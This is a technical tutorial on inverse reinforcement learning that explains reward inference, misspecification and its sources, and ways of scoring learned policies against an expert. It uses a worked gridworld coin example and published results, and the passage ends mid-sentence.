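# Errors in rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and what they cost the policy compared with the expert

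## Learning a reward from an expert, and where errors enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores well under it. IRL instead starts with an expert's behaviour, such as a taxi driver's choice of routes, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers then usually train a new agent on the inferred reward. If that reward is wrong, the new agent may achieve less of what the expert cared about than the expert did.

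People learn rewards from experts because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Even putting a peg in a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera pixels (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without using a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy can reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular junction, but it may fail at junctions the expert never visited. A reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs still ranks the options at those junctions.

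### Rewards, returns and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

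"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as G and its average under a policy as J:

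G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

J(π) = E[G], over trajectories that π produces

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible J. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of that:

regret(π) = max J − J(π)

The J in this formula uses the true reward, the reward function that expresses what the expert or designer wants. It does not use the learned reward, which is the one an IRL method outputs. Few experts are optimal, so experts have regret too, and a policy can match its expert exactly and still have regret.

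### The problem as posed in 2000

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. The dynamics and discount factor are known, and the task is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

For a finite set of states, and a reward that depends only on the state, they found an exact test. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁. Let Pₐ be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the subject, gives the result: the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

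(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The condition is easiest to read from the right. The product (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state if the expert keeps taking a₁. Multiplying it by Pₐ₁ − Pₐ gives, for each state, how much higher the expected return is after taking a₁ than after taking a. The condition is that this number is never negative.

These are linear inequalities in R, so linear programming can solve them. But R = 0 is also a solution, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal when nothing earns a reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the solutions, they proposed heuristics that favor rewards under which the expert's action is much better than the next best one, and rewards that are zero in most states. These heuristics rule out trivial solutions, but they are only assumptions about what a reward should look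 like, and the expert's real reward may not fit them.

### Three models of how an expert acts

The 2000 formulation assumes that the expert is optimal. Any IRL method needs a behavioural model of this kind, which is an assumed rule for how a demonstrator's reward produces their policy. The method inverts this rule to infer the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour. Three models dominate the literature, and two of them use Q⋆(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

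Under *optimality*, the expert only takes actions that maximise Q⋆(s, a). A single slip contradicts the model.

Under *Boltzmann rationality*, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought into the field, the expert takes every action sometimes and good actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

where b runs over all the actions. The literature calls β a temperature, which is confusing, because a higher β means less noise.

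Under *maximum causal entropy*, the expert maximises return plus a bonus for keeping its options open:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities in a given state. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action there, and largest if it picks all actions equally often. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, but with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value that includes future bonuses in place of Q⋆.

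That last difference can change the answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first leg, while route 3 is separate from the start. A Boltzmann driver sees two equally good first moves, so they take route 3 half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A maximum entropy driver takes each route a third of the time.

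If a driver takes each route a third of the time, the maximum entropy model with α = 1 infers equal rewards for all three. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers that route 3 is worse than the others by log 2, or about 0.69, even though the driver doesn't dislike it. Only that difference gives a two-thirds probability of starting on the shared leg under this model. Both models fit the data perfectly, so goodness of fit cannot reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a reward computed under a wrong decision model is still well defined but need not be the agent's.

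### The maximum entropy loop

Most of the IRL methods that have scaled to large problems descend from the maximum entropy approach. In its simplest version the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features that somebody has chosen (road type, speed limit, number of lanes) and θ is a list of unknown weights. The feature counts of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. Gleave and Toyer set out the loop, here with α = 1:

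1. Guess the weights θ. All zeros will do.
2. Solve for the policy that a maximum entropy expert would follow under those weights. This means working backwards from the final time step with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) and Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], after which π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
3. Run that policy forward through the dynamics and add up its expected feature counts.
4. Subtract these from the expert's average counts in the demonstrations, and move θ a small step in the direction of the difference. Go back to step 2 until the counts agree.

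For example, a commuter might drive over a bridge on eight of ten mornings and through a tunnel on the other two. The only feature is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel. With θ = 0, the model policy takes the bridge half the time, against the commuter's 0.8, so the gap is 0.3. Adding this gap to θ makes θ = 0.3, and the model then takes the bridge 57% of the time. The next step raises θ to about 0.53 and the share to 63%. The updates converge to θ = log 4, or about 1.39, where the model takes the bridge 80% of the time. This procedure is maximum likelihood estimation, since it finds the weights that make the observed trips most probable.

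Ziebart and colleagues tested an early version in 2008 on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features to describe each stretch of road. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann-style model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The 2008 version assigned probabilities to whole paths, which makes the modelled expert too risk-seeking when outcomes depend on chance. The causal form above corrects this. Later researchers replaced the linear reward with neural networks and applied the method to camera images and simulated robots. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoided the alternating loop by first estimating the expert's policy and then solving a linear equation to recover a reward from it.

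Matching the expert's feature counts guarantees the expert's true return if the true reward is also linear in the features. If its weights are θ⋆, the true return of any policy is the dot product of θ⋆ and the policy's feature counts, so two policies with equal counts earn equal true return whatever θ⋆ is. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the counts differ by at most ε (in Euclidean distance) and θ⋆ has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

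But the guarantee depends heavily on the features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that they "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about", and matching the counts of the listed features does not guarantee a match on the unlisted ones. The guarantee also applies only to the randomising policy from step 2. Training an ordinary reinforcement learner on the finished reward produces a different policy, which takes the bridge all ten mornings. This policy is better than the commuter's if the two tunnel trips were mistakes, but much worse if the commuter took the tunnel because high winds made the bridge dangerous and the features don't include wind.

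### Two purposes

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitation learning, which aims to replicate an expert's behaviour, from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what somebody wants.

In imitation learning, the reward is a means to good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, yet its policy performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that unknown reward. The feature-count argument explains how this is possible.

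The goal of preference elicitation is to learn the reward itself, so a learned reward that reproduces every observed choice but doesn't match the expert's actual preferences is a failure. A good imitation of past behavior is little help to a biologist who wants to know what an animal is after, or to an engineer whose system will act on a person's behalf in new situations.

Transfer means using a reward learned under one set of dynamics or one layout to train a policy under another. It resembles imitation, but its requirements are closer to those of elicitation. The prospect of transfer is one of the main reasons to use IRL, since a cloned policy is tied to the environment it came from. But *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, under the entropy model, demonstrations from one fixed MDP leave part of the reward undetermined. The commuter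 example shows why. If each route has its own feature, a reward of 1.39 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel predicts the same route probabilities as 0 for the bridge and −1.39 for the tunnel. Now suppose the commuter can also work from home, at a reward of 0. The first reward makes the bridge clearly better than staying home, while the second makes them equal, and the ten mornings provide no evidence about which is right.

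### Where the errors come from

Reward misspecification is a difference between the learned and the true reward that can change which policies are preferred. In IRL it has three main sources.

- Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, and partial identifiability is the condition in which even unlimited demonstrations leave more than one candidate. Some of the differences are harmless, such as potential shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged), but Gleave and Toyer warn that many others change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.
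- The behavioural model can be wrong, so that the method reads a habit, a mistake or a different kind of planning as a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.
- The demonstrations can be few, or can miss parts of the environment. Ten mornings pin down the commuter's fondness for the bridge only roughly, and they contain no information at all about a ferry that wasn't running.

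Errors in a learned reward differ from errors in a reward that a person wrote by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, for which the best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Both kinds of error can produce a capable policy with high regret, but the vacuum's designer can find the fault by reading the rule and fix it by writing another. In IRL, nobody chose the faulty numbers. They can be wrong even when the code has no bugs and the expert is excellent, so one has to look for the fault in the demonstrations and the assumptions that turned them into a reward. The distinction is less clear for features, which a person picks by hand in the linear version. If that person leaves out the wind, more demonstrations with the same features won't fix the error.

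## Scoring the policy against the expert: a gridworld with one missed coin

An engineer who has trained a policy on a learned reward usually wants a single number that compares the policy with the expert. Several such measures are in use, and they can give very different results. A gridworld small enough to solve by hand shows why.

An agent starts in cell (0, 0), with cells written as (column, row). At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and receives a reward of −1. Reaching the exit at (4, 0) adds 6 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after six steps. One cell holds a coin, which adds 4 the first time the agent enters that cell. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum. To satisfy the Markov property, the state must include the agent's position, the number of steps left and whether the coin is still there.

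In layout A the coin is at (2, 0), on the straight line from start to exit. In layout B it is at (2, 1), one row off that line. The expert acts optimally under the true reward. The learned reward has the right values for steps and the exit but leaves out the coin, and the learner acts optimally under this reward.

| Layout | Expert's true return | Learner's true return | Return ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
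| A, coin at (2, 0) | 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 | 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B, coin at (2, 1) | 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In layout A, the learner heads for the exit and happens to pick up the coin on the way. In layout B, the expert takes two extra steps to fetch the coin, while the learner walks past it. Demonstrations from layout A could not have prevented this error, because they are equally consistent with coin weights of 0 and 4.

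### The loss comes all at once

Let w be the coin's value under the learned reward. In layout B, the detour is worth 6 + w − 6 = w to the learner, and the straight path is worth 2. So the learner fetches the coin if w is above 2, ignores it if w is below 2, and is indifferent if w is exactly 2.

The true return therefore jumps from 2 to 4 at w = 2 and is flat everywhere else. With a weight of 2.1, which is wrong by almost half, the policy still matches the expert's return, as it does with a weight of 400. With a weight of 1.9, it earns half the expert's return, the same as with a weight of 0. An engineer who improves the estimate from 0 to 1.9 will see no change in the score and may well conclude that the work was wasted, even though raising the weight by another 0.2 would double the return.

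The threshold is the total step penalty for the detour, two steps at 1 each, and would fall to 1 if the penalty were 0.5 per step. It has little to do with the coin's true value. This is why bounds on regret that start from the size of the reward error have to allow for a small error that happens to change the policy's choice.

### Ratio, regret and normalised score

Three scores are common. One is regret, the learner's shortfall from the best possible return. The other two compare the learner with the expert, and J is again the expected true return:

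return ratio = J(learner) / J(expert)

normalised score = (J(learner) − J(baseline)) / (J(expert) − J(baseline))

The baseline is a simple policy that scores 0 on this scale. In the coin grid, we can use the policy that waits for all six steps and earns −6. The learner then scores (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.8 in layout B.

A good score should not depend on bookkeeping. Adding a fixed bonus to every episode, whatever the agent does, changes nobody's preferences, and neither does multiplying all rewards by 10. Here is what happens to the scores in layout B:

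| Change to the true reward | Expert | Learner | Waiting | Return ratio | Normalised score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| add 10 per episode | 14 | 12 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 2 |
| subtract 3 per episode | 1 | −1 | −9 | −1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| subtract 5 per episode | −1 | −3 | −11 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| multiply by 10 | 40 | 20 | −60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 |

The ratio can take almost any value for the same behaviour. When both returns are negative, a worse policy gets a higher ratio. This happens in practice because many tasks have only negative rewards. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) tested three methods on a sailing problem where the reward is minus the travel time. The expert earned −11.76. One method matched that, another earned −1,630 and the last −15,440. Divided by the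 expert's return, these are 1, 139 and 1,313, so treating a higher ratio as better ranks the methods in reverse order.

Regret ignores constants but changes with the units. The normalised score ignores both.

The constant has to be added per episode, though. A constant added per step would change the two routes' returns by different amounts, because the detour takes six steps and the straight path takes four. If the reward for each step were −2 instead of −1, both routes in layout B would earn −2, and missing the coin would not lower the policy's return.

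### The two ends of the scale

The normalised score's weakness is that it depends on the choice of baseline. In layout B, the learner scores 0.8 against the waiting policy, because it does much better than doing nothing. It scores 0 against a policy that ignores coins and always walks straight to the exit, because the learner has learned nothing about coins and takes the same route.

Most researchers use a random policy as the baseline. *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula, which divides the learner's gain over the random policy by the expert's gain over it, then multiplies by 100. The paper takes its random and expert scores from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behaviour that provides them as constants.

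A random baseline works poorly when random behaviour is catastrophic. *Co-Design Gym* (2026), a benchmark for optimising a robot's body and its controller together, has a task where the scale runs from the random policy's return of −53,173 to 720. A policy that earns 0 scores 98.7 out of 100, and one that earns −1,000 scores 96.8, so nearly any policy that avoids the catastrophe scores close to an expert. The top of the scale is a theoretical maximum or a physical cap, and several of these are loose upper bounds, so on some tasks no policy may be able to score 100.

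Others set the scale from data. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets 0 at the lowest return in its weakest dataset and 1 at the return of the best single expert trajectory. On one simulated ant task, these returns are 895 and 2,124. A policy that earns 1,500 gets a normalised score of 0.49, although its return is 71% of the expert's best. The expert's average score is below 1 unless all its trajectories are equally good.

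Some papers then clip the result. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits scores to the range between the random policy's and the expert's. This keeps one very low score from dominating an average, but it also hides how badly that policy did. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one of the methods that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tried on random gridworlds scored −22.2, clearly worse than acting at random, and clipping would have changed that score to 0.

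The expert, which sets the other end of the scale, can also make scores misleading. Suppose the expert in layout B always fetches the coin but fails to reach the exit in time on half its attempts. The failed attempts earn 4 − 6 = −2, so the expert averages 1. The learner still ignores the coin and earns 2, so its return ratio is now 2 and its normalised score is 1.14. Its regret remains 2, because the best possible return is still 4.

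*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that a normalised score above 100 means that the policy outperforms the reference expert. Such a score is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, because a policy trained on a roughly correct reward can outperform an expert who makes many mistakes simply by making fewer.

### Why a wrong reward can match the expert

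The perfect score in layout A is an instance of the feature-count guarantee: if the true reward is linear in the features, a policy with nearly the expert's counts earns nearly the expert's return, whatever reward lies behind it. Abbeel and Ng proved this in 2004 for k features that lie between 0 and 1 and true weights w⋆ whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With μ(π) for the policy's feature counts and μ_E for the expert's, the argument takes one line:

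|J(π) − J(expert)| = |w⋆·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w⋆‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds when the counts are within ε of each other, because w⋆ has length at most 1. The bound holds for every linear reward whose weight vector has length at most 1, so using it doesn't require knowing w⋆.

To find such a policy, they use this loop:

1. Start with a random policy and work out its feature counts.
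2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, no reward with bounded weights makes the expert beat every policy in the collection by more than ε. Some mixture of these policies then has feature counts within ε of the expert's, where a mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. The algorithm uses the weights in step 2 only to find the next policy, and the final weights may be nothing like w⋆.

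The loop needs a number of rounds that grows like k / ((1 − γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. It also needs an estimate of μ_E from demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,900 trajectories, for a task where no return can exceed 10. The formula is very cautious. In their own gridworld experiments a few trajectories were enough to get close to the expert.

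In the coin grid, the natural features are steps taken, exits reached and coins collected. In layout A, the expert and the learner both have counts of (4, 1, 1), so their returns are equal under any weights, including those that give the coin zero or negative reward. In layout B, the expert's counts are (6, 1, 1) and the learner's are (4, 1, 0), which are √5 or about 2.24 apart. The true weights (−1, 6, 4) have length 7.28, so the inequality limits the gap in returns to 16.3. The actual gap is 2, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful.

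So the guarantee applies only to a policy in the environment where someone compared the counts, and it doesn't carry over when the learned reward is used in another environment. If the expert had also given demonstrations in layout B, the missing coin would have shown up in the counts, and the loop would have continued until it found a policy that collects it.

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024), a later descendant, shows even more clearly how little the reward has to resemble the expert's. It uses the gap in feature counts itself as the reward. In layout B, the expert takes two more steps than the learner and collects one more coin, so this rule would give the learner a reward of 2 for every step and 1 for the coin, up to a common scale. These rewards badly misdescribe what the expert wants, since the expert is penalized for each step,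 but they push the learner towards the expert's counts and change as the gap changes.

The guarantee also limits how far the policy's return can rise above the expert's, so a policy that matches a poor expert's counts earns a poor return. A policy that beats the expert must have different counts.

Abbeel and Ng also consider the case where the features miss part of the true reward. If the missing part has size at most η in every state, the policy's shortfall grows only in proportion to η, but the constant can be large. Over an episode, the missing part can add up to η/(1 − γ) in either direction. With γ = 0.9 that is 10η, so the expert's return and the policy's can differ by up to 20η.

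### Scores in published experiments

The return ratio dates from the same time as the guarantee. Abbeel and Ng plotted the policy's performance divided by the expert's on a 128 × 128 grid, with 64 square regions as features and a 30% chance that any move went astray. The plot showed that copying the expert's actions required far more demonstrations than IRL.

Ratia and colleagues objected to the random rewards used in many such tests, because a method can often do well on a random grid just by finding the goal. They built grids with more structure, but the three methods they tested still scored close to one another on two of them. In one, the agent must walk along a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a slightly better corner. The expert earned 0.996, the best method 0.987 and the other two above 0.95. In the other, where the agent has to stay on a path, the expert earned 0.936 and all three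 methods earned about the same.

On the sailing problem, the returns of the same three methods spanned a factor of a thousand. Counting how often a method matches the expert's actions is a poor substitute for measuring return. The method that earned −1,630 chose the expert's action in 91% of states, and the one that earned −15,440 did so in 84%. Most of the loss came from a few moves into the wind, which the true reward weights at −100,000.

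Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, divided the learned policy's return by that of the true optimal policy, which avoids the problem of a weak expert. Their grid is a 16 × 16 room where even rows give higher rewards than odd ones, but the optimal policy does not reveal this. Their method learns from demonstrators of four ranks, the worst of which keeps to the odd rows and walks the wrong way. Its ratio was consistently at least 20% better than that of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, whose policy treated even and odd rows alike. This need not contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which covers the best policy in the collection or a mixture of the policies, not the policy that is optimal for the last set of weights.

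Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, inferred a reward on a 7 × 7 grid from an agent that was still learning. They then trained a new policy on this reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward. The new policy earned 57.84 on average (standard deviation 0.95) and the policy trained on the true reward earned 57.46 (standard deviation 4.20), a ratio of 1.007. Given those standard deviations, the two performed about equally well. When the inference step used a network with 32 hidden units instead of the observed agent's 16, the new policy earned only 46.86, a ratio of 0.82.

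Training a second policy on the true reward is a useful control, because a learner can fall short of the expert for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), an agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than an agent without it on a 7 × 7 grid with a limit of 32 steps. Most of the gap vanished once the memoryless agent received the step number as an input. Someone who had trained the original memoryless agent on a learned reward and compared it with an expert could easily have blamed the reward for failures caused by the missing step number.

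In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100. Each method learned from five demonstrations of five steps each, which together cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. A slow but accurate sampling method scored 75.4, their own faster method scored 70.8, and an older fast method scored −22.2.

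They also scored the same policies by the inferred rewards, averaging over all the rewards that the demonstrations left plausible. The two good methods scored 112 and 106, while the truly optimal policy scored 64. The same reversal occurs in the coin grid, where the learner's straight path in layout B is worth 2 under the learned reward and the expert's detour is worth 0. A high score on the learned reward shows that training went well, but it doesn't show whether the reward is right.

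Many papers report the policy's raw return next to the expert's. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) did this for three simulated robots in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the rewards included random penalties for unsafe motion, the learned policy for the two-legged Walker2d earned 1,526 ± 148 and the expert earned 1,478 ± 200. The ratio is 1.03, but the difference of 48 is well within the noise. They had also trained that expert to avoid bad outcomes rather than to maximise its average return, so average return doesn't quite measure what it was trained to do. With the ordinary rewards, the same method's ratios were 0.64, 0.97 and 0.85 on the three robots.

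### Seeds, episodes and layouts

In practice, each J is an average over a limited number of episodes, and noise in the expert's average distorts a ratio the most. The expert who reaches the exit half the time has a true average of 1, but four episodes can give an estimate of −2, −0.5, 1, 2.5 or 4. The learner earns 2 every time, so its return ratio is then −1, −4, 2, 0.8 or 0.5.

More episodes fix this, but not the differences between training runs. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines its random choices, and two seeds can produce quite different policies from the same reward. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how fast this uncertainty shrinks with more seeds in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The 95% interval around the average score was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks,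 three runs happened to agree closely, but the results of the next 17 contradicted them. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that the average is reliable.

Reveron-Fonseca worked out how many seeds a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On that gridworld, three seeds are enough for a gap of 20 percentage points, 11 for a gap of 10, and 43 for a gap of 5. Playing each trained policy three more times only reduces the number of seeds for the 5-point gap from 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

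Yes-or-no results are much noisier. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned once success stayed above a threshold at two checks in a row, but replaying the saved policies reversed the result for 8 of 30 runs. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) trains a fresh policy on the finished reward and averages its return over 100 episodes, which is sound. It also counts the steps until the policy reaches 90% of the expert's performance, and that count may be unreliable in the same way.

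Running more seeds or episodes does not replace testing on more layouts. Reveron-Fonseca needs 21 seeds to estimate the gap between the two agents to within 5 points on a fixed set of 64 maps. The same precision on new maps takes 178 seeds, and no number of seeds is enough to estimate the memoryless agent's own score that precisely on new maps. The coin grid is an extreme case, because a thousand runs in layout A all give a ratio of exactly 1. If the coin lies off the path in one layout out of ten, a test on ten random layouts still has a 35% chance of missing the problem.

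### Which score to report

Regret is the best choice when somebody can compute the optimal policy and the reward has meaningful units, such as minutes of travel. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change regret, and a weak expert can't make the learner look better, because regret compares the learner with the optimal policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports regret for its gridworlds, where the optimal policy is easy to find. For most robots nobody knows the optimal policy, so the nearest substitute is the expert's return minus the learner's.

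The return ratio suits rewards with a natural zero, such as the number of parcels delivered, provided the expert scores well above zero. "The robot delivers 90% as many parcels as the expert" is clear, but the same percentage means very little for a reward that mixes bonuses and penalties.

Normalised scores are mainly useful for averaging over tasks with different scales. They should come with the baseline's name and return, and without clipping.

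The raw returns of the learner, the expert and the baseline should appear next to whichever main score is used, along with the numbers of seeds, episodes and layouts. Readers can calculate the ratio and the normalised score from the raw returns, but they can't recover the returns from a ratio. Different kinds of layout should also have separate rows, because the learner's average ratio over layouts A and B is 0.75 even though it doesn't score 0.75 on either.

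## Working out what the demonstrations can identify

Most IRL programs output a single reward, although the demonstrations usually fit many others equally well. Before trusting that reward, it is worth finding the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the behavioural model would produce the observed policy. If all the rewards in this set lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the policy will run, it doesn't matter which one the program returned.

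In the coin grid, the set is easy to find when only the coin's weight w is unknown. The expert in layout A walks straight to the exit and collects the coin on the way, which earns 6 + w − 4 = 2 + w. It could instead walk round the coin through row 1, which takes six steps and earns 6 − 6 = 0. Staying in the grid until time runs out earns −6 without the coin and w − 6 with it. The straight path earns more than all of these alternatives when w is above −2, so the demonstrations fit every such weight. At exactly −2, the expert would be indifferent between the straight path and the way round.

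So these demonstrations don't show whether the expert mildly dislikes coins or loves them. The range includes weights above and below 2, the threshold for fetching the coin in layout B. An engineer can work this out before training any policy.

The set grows if the other weights are unknown too. Let c be the reward per step and e the reward for exiting. The straight path earns 4c + e + w, and comparing it with each alternative gives four conditions:

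- c ≤ 0, or the expert would wait before leaving;
- w ≥ 2c, or it would walk round the coin;
- e ≥ 2c, or it would take the coin and stay;
- e + w ≥ 2c, or it would stay and avoid the coin.

With c = −1, e and w can both be zero, which describes an expert who cares about neither the coin nor the exit bonus and just wants to stop walking. All three weights can also be zero.

### Why a zero reward always fits

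Zero is feasible for every optimal expert, as the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows:

(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry

If R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, whatever the expert did. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the fact that R(s) is the same for every action, so actions differ only in where they lead. A reward with the same value in every state therefore also satisfies the condition, because no action can lead to a better state. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution, so the feasible set is a cone with zero at its tip.

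Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates the whole set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. At step h, a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a) · 1{the expert never takes a in s}

The last factor is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. V can be any function that is zero after the final step, and A can be any function that is never negative. The paper also limits rewards to between −1 and 1. In a feasible reward, V sets how good each state is. Each action gets the reward that makes its expected total equal the state's chosen value, minus a penalty A if the expert never takes that action.

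Setting V = 0 and A = 1 gives a reward that penalizes the agent for each action the expert would not have taken. This reward is feasible for any optimal expert in any environment, and it contains no information about why the expert acted as it did.

### Changes that preserve the ordering of policies

Some of the differences between feasible rewards are harmless, because the rewards still rank all policies in the same order. If R₁ is the original reward and R₂ the altered one, three kinds of change have this property:

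- *Potential shaping*: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state.
- *S′-redistribution*: E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a, with the average taken over the next state s′.
- *Positive scaling*: R₂ = k · R₁ for some number k > 0.

Scaling the reward by k multiplies every policy's expected return by k. Redistribution does not change expected returns, because it changes only how an action's average reward is spread over the possible outcomes. It can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

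Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents the work by Ng, Harada and Russell that introduced potential shaping as a way to guide a learner while keeping good policies good. The proof adds up the extra reward along a trajectory:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each positive term cancels with the next negative one, except the last, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], which depends only on where episodes start, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

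The coin grid has no discounting, so the leftover term doesn't shrink. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires Φ to be zero in terminal states. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the exit while the episode lasts, and zero afterwards. Each step towards the exit then has a reward of 0, and each step away has a reward of −2. In layout B, the expert's return rises from 4 to 8 and the learner's from 2 to 6. The shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, but someone reading it might conclude that the expert doesn't mind walking.

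Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of shaping in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ = −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 per step. The coin grid does end, and Φ must be zero at the end, so adding a constant to its reward isn't shaping. That is why raising the step penalty there could change whether the coin was worth fetching.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a finite MDP where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

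### Why a noisy expert reveals more

How much the demonstrations identify depends on the behavioural model. The Boltzmann model is the easiest to analyse. Taking the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives

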